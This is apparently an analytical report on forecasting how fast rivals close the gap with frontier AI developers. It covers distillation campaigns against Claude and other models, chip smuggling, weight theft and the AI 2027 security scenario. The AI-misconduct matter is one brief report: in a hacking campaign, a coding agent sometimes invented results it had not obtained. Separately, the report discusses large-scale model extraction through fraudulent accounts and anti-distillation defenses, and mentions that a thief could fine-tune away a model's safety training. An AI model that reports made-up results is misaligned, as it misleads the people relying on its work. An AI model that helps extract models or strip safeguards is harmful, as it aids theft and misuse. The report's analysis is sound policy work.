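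How much a follower gains from distillation depends a good deal on the training it does afterwards. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students that learned from a teacher before reinforcement learning ended up clearly better than students that had no teacher. But a teacher isn't essential. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's examples, and that this worked, though less efficiently. Beren thinks that the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and checking the answers reliably, and that a laboratory has to solve those itself.

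In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data of its own and the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Even there, he writes, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of a long process. He thinks distillation is contributing less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so access to the newest American model may matter less than it seems.

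### The campaigns that developers and governments have reported

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic told two US senators in June about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming these four companies and two others. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describe the accusations against each company.

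| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies say it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, legal skills and multi-step tasks, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, mathematics and reinforcement-learning data, from Claude, GPT and Gemini models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, from Claude and Gemini models |
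| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Customer service and multi-step work, from Claude models and GPT-5 |
| StepFun | No figure | Reasoning and coding, from Claude and GPT-5 models |
| Z.ai | No figure | Reasoning, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

Alibaba's campaign used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in 45 days, about as many as the other three campaigns combined. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would be normal for a working programmer. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to senior Moonshot staff.

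Google has also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, and OpenAI described similar activity in a letter to a House committee. The reported counts are minimums because each developer sees only part of the total. CNAS notes that when customers reach a model through a cloud company, that company's privacy promises may stop the developer from seeing the prompts. However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions without its logs.

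CyberScoop quotes the three agencies as writing that these campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies said the campaigns began in late 2024 and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of them. That is a weaker claim than that the government ordered them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

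Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private. A US official told Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, that at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Anthropic agrees that the technique is standard but objects to the use of false accounts and breaches of its terms.

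Not all of the advisory's details show that distillation made a difference. For example, the agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1. But several of the American models they list, including GPT-5, can only have contributed to later updates, because they came out after the original versions of V3 and R1.

The agencies also say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5's launch (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Customers could use Fable 5 on only about half of those days because it was withdrawn in June. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot may well have added some Fable 5 data in the last weeks of training, but that left little time for the data to change much.

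### How the volumes compare with what a model needs

Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is roughly 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model he worked on. If the average exchange had only 1,000 tokens, the two companies would have collected about 16 billion, less than the Olmo 3 set. The higher figures are more likely because coding sessions are long, but long sessions also repeat a lot of text, and the distillers would have discarded some of the rest.

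Pre-training needs far more. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the number of tokens is roughly:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 18 trillion

Even 400 billion tokens is only about 2 per cent of that. The campaigns could have supplied much of what a company needed for fine-tuning, but the company still had to pre-train a model or start from someone else's open weights.

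Totals can also hide large differences between companies. CNAS argues that, even divided among the three companies in Anthropic's February report, the data would exceed R1's fine-tuning set, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude. An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that set, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 3.75 billion tokens, less than the set itself. Lambert expected those exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American developers, as the advisory alleges.

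### How much of the gap distillation explains

Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official believes it is the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers say it is one factor among several. Most people in this argument have a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls, which it says distillation undermines. On the other side, Beren's company, Zyphra, and Lambert's institute both train on other models' outputs.

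Chinese models have lagged American ones by a steady few months since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that this fits a cycle of distilling each American model better than it fits independent innovation, and suggests that the American lead might otherwise be far larger than seven months. But the lag would also be steady if Chinese companies' computing power stayed at a roughly constant fraction of their rivals', which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. The lag has not always been so steady. Epoch AI estimates that it has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

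CNAS makes a better argument, that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to this trouble if they gained nothing from it. This is good evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs, but weak evidence that it is worth a lot, because queries are cheap compared with training a model. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds a deliberate effort by Chinese researchers, in their papers, to distil advanced reasoning, but we likewise can't tell from this how much the distillation helped.

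A model's strengths and weaknesses don't settle how much it owes to distillation. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judges that model "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. Distillation could explain this pattern, since it mostly helps post-training, but so could a company having good engineers and too few chips. CNAS accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate the two explanations. A clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

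A forecaster can still get a rough figure by converting savings in computing power into time. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower approach broad frontier capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. By the estimates used above for stolen insights, the leaders' effective computing power grows about 15-fold a year, so a *k*-fold saving is worth 12 × log *k* ÷ log 15 months.

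| Saving in computing power | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.8 months |
| 2-fold | 3.1 months |
| 3-fold | 4.9 months |
| 5-fold | 7.1 months |
| 7-fold | 8.6 months |

The bottom row is close to an upper limit for at least one model, Kimi K2.5, because distillation is only one of several possible explanations for its sevenfold saving. Epoch's evidence also comes largely from small student models trained on much stronger teachers. A leading Chinese laboratory already has a strong model, so it has less to gain from a teacher. Savings of 1.5 to 3 times seem most plausible, which gives two to five months.

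If Chinese models trail by seven months now, they would then trail by nine to twelve without distillation, so distillation removes between a fifth and two-fifths of the lag. That is closer to "one factor among several" than to "the main reason". It does not rule out the official's view, though, because that view is about how far the gap has narrowed. If the gap had shrunk from Epoch's maximum of 14 months to seven, distillation would have to account for more than three and a half of those seven months to be the main reason, and the range of two to five months includes values above and below that threshold.

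A follower that lost access would not necessarily lose the whole saving permanently. Beren argues that Chinese laboratories could pay Chinese experts to write the training examples instead, as American companies already do with their own experts, and that they prefer distillation because it is cheaper. CNAS counters that China's industry for such data is underdeveloped. If both are right, a cutoff would hurt until that industry grew. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

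### What distillation looks like in a forecast

Stolen weights can remove a follower's lag overnight, while distillation shortens it gradually as new teacher models appear and new student models finish training. A forecast should therefore treat distillation as a change in the follower's pace.

The timing of distillation depends on when the leader releases its models. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April. A follower that spends six weeks collecting answers and three months training and testing would have its own version in mid-August, seven and a half months after the original was finished. Faster collection would help only slightly. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but it still had to train on what it collected. If the developer delayed the release by two months, the follower would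 normally finish two months later too.

It would not slip if another company sold a model that was nearly as good. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers could not use. But the US agencies say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and GPT-5.5 scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. Distillation may or may not explain the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but Z.ai could have used a teacher model of about that standard without access to Mythos Preview.

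Imitation alone does not put a follower ahead of the leader, because the student learns to produce the teacher's answers. The White House went further in April, saying that models made by covert distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Lambert adds that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he believes helped train it. A student can overtake its teacher through later reinforcement learning, better data or distillation from several teachers. A forecaster who expects a follower to take the lead therefore needs evidence that the follower uses these methods well, and should expect distillation to save less time as the gap closes.

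### What defences can change

Hiding a model's reasoning is a weaker defence against distillation than it first appears. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that student models that saw only summaries of a teacher's reasoning did worse at first, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. A forecaster who reads that a defence works should check whether researchers tested the student before or after reinforcement learning.

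Developers can also alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), more queries helped the student when the alterations were mild but hardly at all when they were strong. But strong alterations also made the teacher much less accurate. Few paying customers would accept the side effects reported in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), where one such method sometimes made a model switch languages mid-reasoning or produce meaningless fragments, even when the final answer was right.

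The US agencies suggest giving altered answers only to suspected distillers, without telling them. This spares most customers but depends on identifying the right accounts. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts would then belong to distillers. The rest would belong to ordinary customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

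Blocking accounts does less harm to customers who can appeal, but distillers can open new accounts. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell general access to their best models, and that no leading laboratory will give up that business soon. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has learned a skill from an American model, the others can distil it from that developer's model, so a defence that stops five of the six named companies might achieve very little.

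Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios. Losing access to the teacher model does not make a finished model worse, but it may slow progress on the next one. If distillation shortens the lag by two to five months, better defences that halved this effect would eventually lengthen the lag by one to two and a half months.

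## Judging whether a recipient can use what it has obtained

A company that distils a stronger model trains the new model itself, so it must already have the chips and engineers to run it, while a thief may have neither. Libya's nuclear programme left centrifuge parts in unopened boxes, and a shortage of uranium held the Soviet Union back even after it had the bomb's design. With AI, chips are the most likely shortage. One copy of a large open-weight model can run on 16 chips, but running 10,000 agents takes at least thousands.

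### Five things to check

| What the recipient needs | How to judge it |
|---|---|
| Chips to run the model | Divide the model's size by the memory of one chip, allow for working space, and multiply by the number of copies |
| Chips to train it further | Allow hundreds to retrain a very large model fully, and tens of thousands to build its successor |
| Engineers | Find out whether the recipient has already run a model of similar size |
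| Supporting software | Find out whether it has code that runs this model on its own kind of chip |
| Time before the model is out of date | Estimate when the recipient could build or download something as good |

A recipient needs chips, engineers and software to use the weights, so a forecaster should multiply the chances of having each one rather than average them. If the chances are 90, 80 and 50 per cent and are independent, the recipient has a 36 per cent chance of running the model, whereas averaging would give 73 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhat above 36 per cent, because a recipient with good engineers can usually write the software too.

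Time limits the value of a stolen model, because the best open-weight model is free to download and, by Raschka's count, about three months behind the best closed models. A thief who took a new model on its release day and needed a month to get it running would have a better model than the free one for about two months. The advantage would last longer if the thief took the model before release, or if open-weight models trail by eight to ten months, as private tests suggest.

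### From one copy to ten thousand agents

Running Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, takes at least 16 H200 chips in practice, which are made by the American company Nvidia. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured its files at 1,561 gigabytes. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 12 chips (1,561 ÷ 141 = 11.1). The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and the chips usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers.

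| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 |

Eight B200s are just 25 gigabytes short of the memory needed, according to Spheron (2026), another rental company. Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s in November, and Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for 32 H100s. Running one copy therefore costs about $1,300 to $1,500 a day, which many criminal groups could afford.

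A user who tested Kimi K3 on 16 H200s posted the results on Moonshot AI's download page. A single request received 16.8 tokens a second. When the user sent 54 requests at once, the chips produced about 147 tokens a second in total, or fewer than three per request. The number of chips that 10,000 agents need therefore depends on how fast each agent has to work:

- Slow agents, 54 to a copy: 10,000 ÷ 54 ≈ 186 copies, and 186 × 16 = 2,976 chips
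- Fast agents, one to a copy: 10,000 × 16 = 160,000 chips

A skilled team would need fewer chips, because total output was still rising at 54 requests and the H200 is poorly suited to Kimi K3's number format. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 newer chips. That rose to 370 when a small model predicted several tokens ahead and Kimi K3 checked the predictions together. But even if a skilled team cut the 160,000 chips to 16,000, renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $770,000 a day.

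Further training takes more memory than running the model. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, which comes to 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, the memory of about 320 H200s. Other methods use less memory because they adjust only a small set of added weights. They would probably be enough for a thief who wanted to remove a model's safety training, which Banerjee lists as one reason to steal a model.

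### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips help a recipient use any model it trains, downloads or steals. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s to China.

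Epoch made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each one sells. The final figure blends the two estimates.

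| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch, from known cases | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch, from Chinese dealers | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
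| Epoch, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the figure in CNAS (2025), and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. Two cases also account for almost 90 per cent of Epoch's total of 282,000, so it could change a lot if either case turned out differently.

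Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large makes Epoch's lower figures easier to believe than those at the bottom of the CNAS range.

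### The prosecutions and Jensen Huang's testimony

The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports. Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but not that all $2.5 billion of equipment reached China. Epoch notes that in the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that only $510 million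 worth of servers did.

The other large case in Epoch's count is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found servers holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Most other cases are much smaller. Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea deal. In one exception, federal authorities arrested a California company owner on suspicion of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds similar methods across five prosecutions, including using companies that looked legitimate, routing shipments through Southeast Asia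 and falsifying labels.

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025.

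In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025, and that Huang did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. Huang's admission is credible because it hurt his company, but it includes no quantity, so it should barely change an estimate of how much smuggling there has been.

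### Smuggled chips and China's other supply

Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. The table below compares Epoch's estimates of smuggling with that supply. It converts the smuggled computing power into time by the method used above for distillation, assuming that effective computing power grows 15-fold a year.

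| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19 per cent | 1 month |
| 660,000 | 35 per cent | 2 months |
| 1.6 million | 57 per cent | Almost 4 months |

These savings assume that China's leading laboratories received the same share of smuggled chips as of other chips, which nobody outside China can check. The measured lag already reflects any saving. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up only about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. That estimate is lower partly because it covers an earlier year, before smugglers began moving large numbers of the newer, faster chips.

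China's legal supply included many H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that counting operations per second leaves out memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do. A banned chip might therefore be more or less useful to a laboratory than its value in H100-equivalents indicates.

Smuggling looks much smaller when compared with the world's supply. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

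None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until recently. McGuire reports that new US rules on 16 November 2026 banned China from renting large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy. The rules also required licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If Chinese companies keep renting on a large scale, a forecaster should count that computing power as illicit instead of legal, without changing the total.

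### Why stolen designs did not give China an F-22

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that rivals struggle to copy them even after successful espionage. Before the First World War, Germany took only three to five years to match Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought. China had far more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. But China's comparable fighter, the J-20, entered service 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior in 2019.

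A country may be unable to use a stolen design for two reasons. First, it needs laboratories, precise machines and experienced staff. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Second, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers have learned it from experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million recreating a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

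The J-20 took about 20 years to develop, roughly as long as the F-22. But China began with experience of building only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so it might have needed much longer without the stolen data.

Political scientists have objected that a determined state can overcome these obstacles. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli replied that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. This answers the objection well for engines, where experience takes years to build up, but less well for technology that a thief can copy in finished form.

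Someone who steals model weights has a finished product, whereas the Pentagon hackers took drawings of an aircraft. The developer's engineers needed a lot of tacit knowledge to choose the data and fix failed training runs, but the thief can use the weights without any of it. The user who tested Kimi K3 got it working within days of its release, on chips that most of the official instructions did not cover. When one program failed because of a memory fault, the user switched to another, which loaded the model in 13 minutes.

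Kimi K3 is an easy case, however, because Moonshot wanted people to run it. The vLLM team had prepared for the release and written new code for the model's unusual design. Someone who stole a model's weights would also have to steal the developer's code for running it, or rebuild that code. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's other secrets too, and a capable team could work out much of the rest from the architecture.

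Tacit knowledge therefore matters little for running a stolen model on tasks such as programming or hacking. Gilli and Gilli's argument is much stronger for training the next model, manufacturing chips and building AI into weapons, which they expected to require long trial and error. One exception is a stolen model that is good at AI research, since it could supply some of the expertise the thief lacks.

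### Four recipients

| | Major AI power | State with few chips | Criminal group | Rival company hiding the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to run the model | Enough for thousands of agents | Enough for dozens of copies | One or a few rented copies | Enough |
| Chips to train it further | Yes | For adaptation, and slowly for new models | Minor changes only | Yes |
| Engineers | Yes | A few | Very few | Yes, but only a handful can know |
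| Software | Yes, with extra work for Chinese chips | Public tools that it must adapt | Needs a ready-made package | Yes |
| Useful time | About 7 months, less set-up | About 3 months, less set-up | About 3 months, less set-up | Until its own models catch up |

China is the obvious example of a major power that might steal an American model. Even the 160,000 chips needed to run fast agents would be less than a tenth of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Smuggled Nvidia chips would make the theft more useful if the model's software was written for them. China's main limit is time, so it would gain most from a model that its developer had not yet released, especially one that could speed up Chinese AI research.

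Woodward and Rogoyski think states with little computing power can run models. Suppose such a state has 1,600 H200s, enough to run 100 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run the size of GPT-5's (6.6 × 10²⁵ operations) would take more than three years. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about three and a half months, so for a model of that size the state would probably run short of experienced engineers before chips. It could also download a model nearly as good as one it might steal, so a theft should change a forecast for this state only slightly.

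The criminal group can afford a copy but may not be able to do much with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends judging such groups on prior knowledge of the field as well as on technical skill, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that shows why prior knowledge matters. State-sponsored Chinese hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But it sometimes invented results, so the hackers had to check them by hand. A group without experienced hackers would find that difficult. The criminal group's prospects would be considerably better if a more capable thief posted the weights online with working software.

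A rival company that steals a model has the chips and engineers to use it, but has to keep the theft secret. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious product. The rival therefore couldn't safely sell access to the stolen model. It could still use the model privately to produce training data, including the full reasoning and word probabilities that ordinary distillers don't see.

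Secrecy would also limit how many people could work on the stolen model. If each person who knew about the theft had a 2 per cent chance of exposing it in a year, a team of 10 would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure and a team of 200 a 98 per cent chance. A forecaster should therefore expect the rival's own models to improve somewhat faster after the theft, rather than expect the rival to launch an equal of the stolen model immediately.

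## Combining the routes into one forecast

A combined forecast estimates how long a rival would take without stealing the model and the chance that a theft shortens that time. In the example below, a 20 per cent yearly chance of theft lowers a rival's average lag only from 12 months to 11.3. But with five such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one gets the model early is 47 per cent.

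### The procedure

1. State the actor, the capability and the date, and whether "having" the capability means holding a copy, running it at scale, training an equal or improving on it.
2. Estimate the lag without a theft of weights.
3. Adjust that lag for the steady routes, such as distillation, hiring and smuggled chips. If the lag comes from training budgets, subtract what these routes save. If it comes from measurement, adjust it only for changes in the routes.
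4. Give each sudden route, such as theft or a leak, a hazard rate.
5. Multiply by the chance that the recipient can use what it gets, and allow for the time it needs to get the model running.
6. Work out what the rivals have in common, such as a shared target or supplier, and whether one would pass the model on to others.
7. Report the chance of success by several dates, not just an average.

### A worked example

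All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a rival would take 12 months to match a new frontier model without stealing it, and that this figure already includes the benefit of distillation. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival steals the weights, and 60 per cent of thefts give it a model that it can run at once. The chance that it has the model early, by month *t*, is:

0.6 × (1 − 0.8^(*t*/12))

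That gives the rival a 6 per cent chance of getting a usable model from theft by month 6 and a 12 per cent chance by month 12. On average, a theft during the year happens slightly before the middle of it, so a usable one shortens the lag by about 6.2 months. This reduces the mean lag by 0.12 × 6.2, or about 0.75 months, to 11.3 months. The median lag stays at 12 months because in 88 per cent of cases the rival gets no usable model from theft.

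With five such rivals, the answer depends heavily on whether they succeed independently.

| How the five rivals are linked | At least one has the model early | All five do |
|---|---|---|
| Each steals, or fails to, independently | 47 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |
| One theft supplies all five, but each may be unable to use it | 20 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| All five succeed or fail together | 12 per cent | 12 per cent |

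The average number of rivals with early access is 0.6 in every row, so a forecaster who reports only that average would miss the difference between many small risks and one large shared risk.

Onward transfer raises every rival's chance of early access. Suppose the five rivals try to steal the model independently and any successful thief immediately gives copies to the other four. The chance of at least one theft in the year is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), so each rival's chance of early access rises from 12 to 40 per cent and its mean lag falls to 9.1 months. The chance that at least one rival can use the model rises from 47 to 67 per cent, because a thief without enough chips can pass the weights to a rival that has enough.

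The 67 per cent is also well above the earlier estimate of a 5 to 20 per cent yearly chance that anyone steals a frontier model's weights from any leading laboratory, so these inputs are too high to describe the real world. If 20 per cent is the total for five equally capable and independent thieves, each has about a 4.4 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one gets a usable model falls from 47 to 12 per cent. Forecasters who estimate a separate rate for each thief should always check the total those rates imply.

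The 12-month baseline is uncertain too. If 9, 12 and 15 months are equally likely, the forecast becomes:

| Rival has the model by | Without theft | With theft |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Month 9 | 33 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Month 12 | 67 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Month 15 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

Theft matters most in the first row, where it raises the risk that the rival has caught up from zero to 6 per cent. By month 12 it makes little difference, because the rival has probably caught up without it.

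### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. "Early" means before the rival would have matched the model without theft, and the last column assumes five independent rivals.

| Change to the example | Early access by month 6 | Early access at any time | Mean lag | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 per cent | 12 per cent | 11.3 months | 47 per cent |
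| 5 per cent yearly chance of theft | 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 11.8 months | 14 per cent |
| 40 per cent yearly chance of theft | 14 per cent | 24 per cent | 10.4 months | 75 per cent |
| 30 per cent of thefts usable | 3 per cent | 6 per cent | 11.6 months | 27 per cent |
| 90 per cent of thefts usable | 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 10.9 months | 63 per cent |
| Three months to get the model running | 3 per cent | 9 per cent | 11.6 months | 38 per cent |
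| 6 months without theft | 6 per cent | 6 per cent | 5.8 months | 28 per cent |
| 24 months without theft | 6 per cent | 22 per cent | 21.2 months | 70 per cent |

The mean lag depends almost entirely on how long the rival would take to catch up without theft. Raising that time from 6 to 24 months adds more than 15 months to the mean lag, while raising the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 40 per cent shortens it by only 1.4 months. Someone forecasting when China will match a particular model should therefore spend most of their effort estimating how long China would take without theft.

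The estimated chance that a rival gets the model early depends most on the theft rate, mainly because that rate is uncertain by a factor of several. The chance that at least one of the five rivals gets it early depends about as much on the links between them. It falls from 47 per cent if they are treated as independent to 12 per cent if they are treated as completely dependent, a bigger change than halving the share of usable thefts would make.

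The inputs also affect one another. If a crackdown on distillation lengthened the rival's lag from 12 to 15 months, a thief would have three more months to succeed. The chance of early access would rise from 12 to 15 per cent, and the mean lag would be 13.9 months. The crackdown would still delay the rival, but the added risk of theft would offset a little of that delay.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

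*AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2.

The theft is based on a security forecast by Dean, a co-author. The forecast applies RAND's five security levels separately to weights and to secrets, and defines them more exactly than RAND did. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights within two months.

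| Date | OpenBrain's weights | OpenBrain's secrets | DeepCent's weights | DeepCent's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Dean's text and figures don't always agree. For example, the text says OpenBrain's secrets reach level 5 in 2028, not in December 2027.

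Dean bases the forecast on companies' incentives. In 2025, American companies gain more from letting about 1,000 employees work freely with the model weights than from limiting access. In 2026, models begin to speed up AI research, so a lead compounds and becomes worth protecting. OpenBrain reaches security level 3, mainly by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres, but that level is not meant to stop a leading state.

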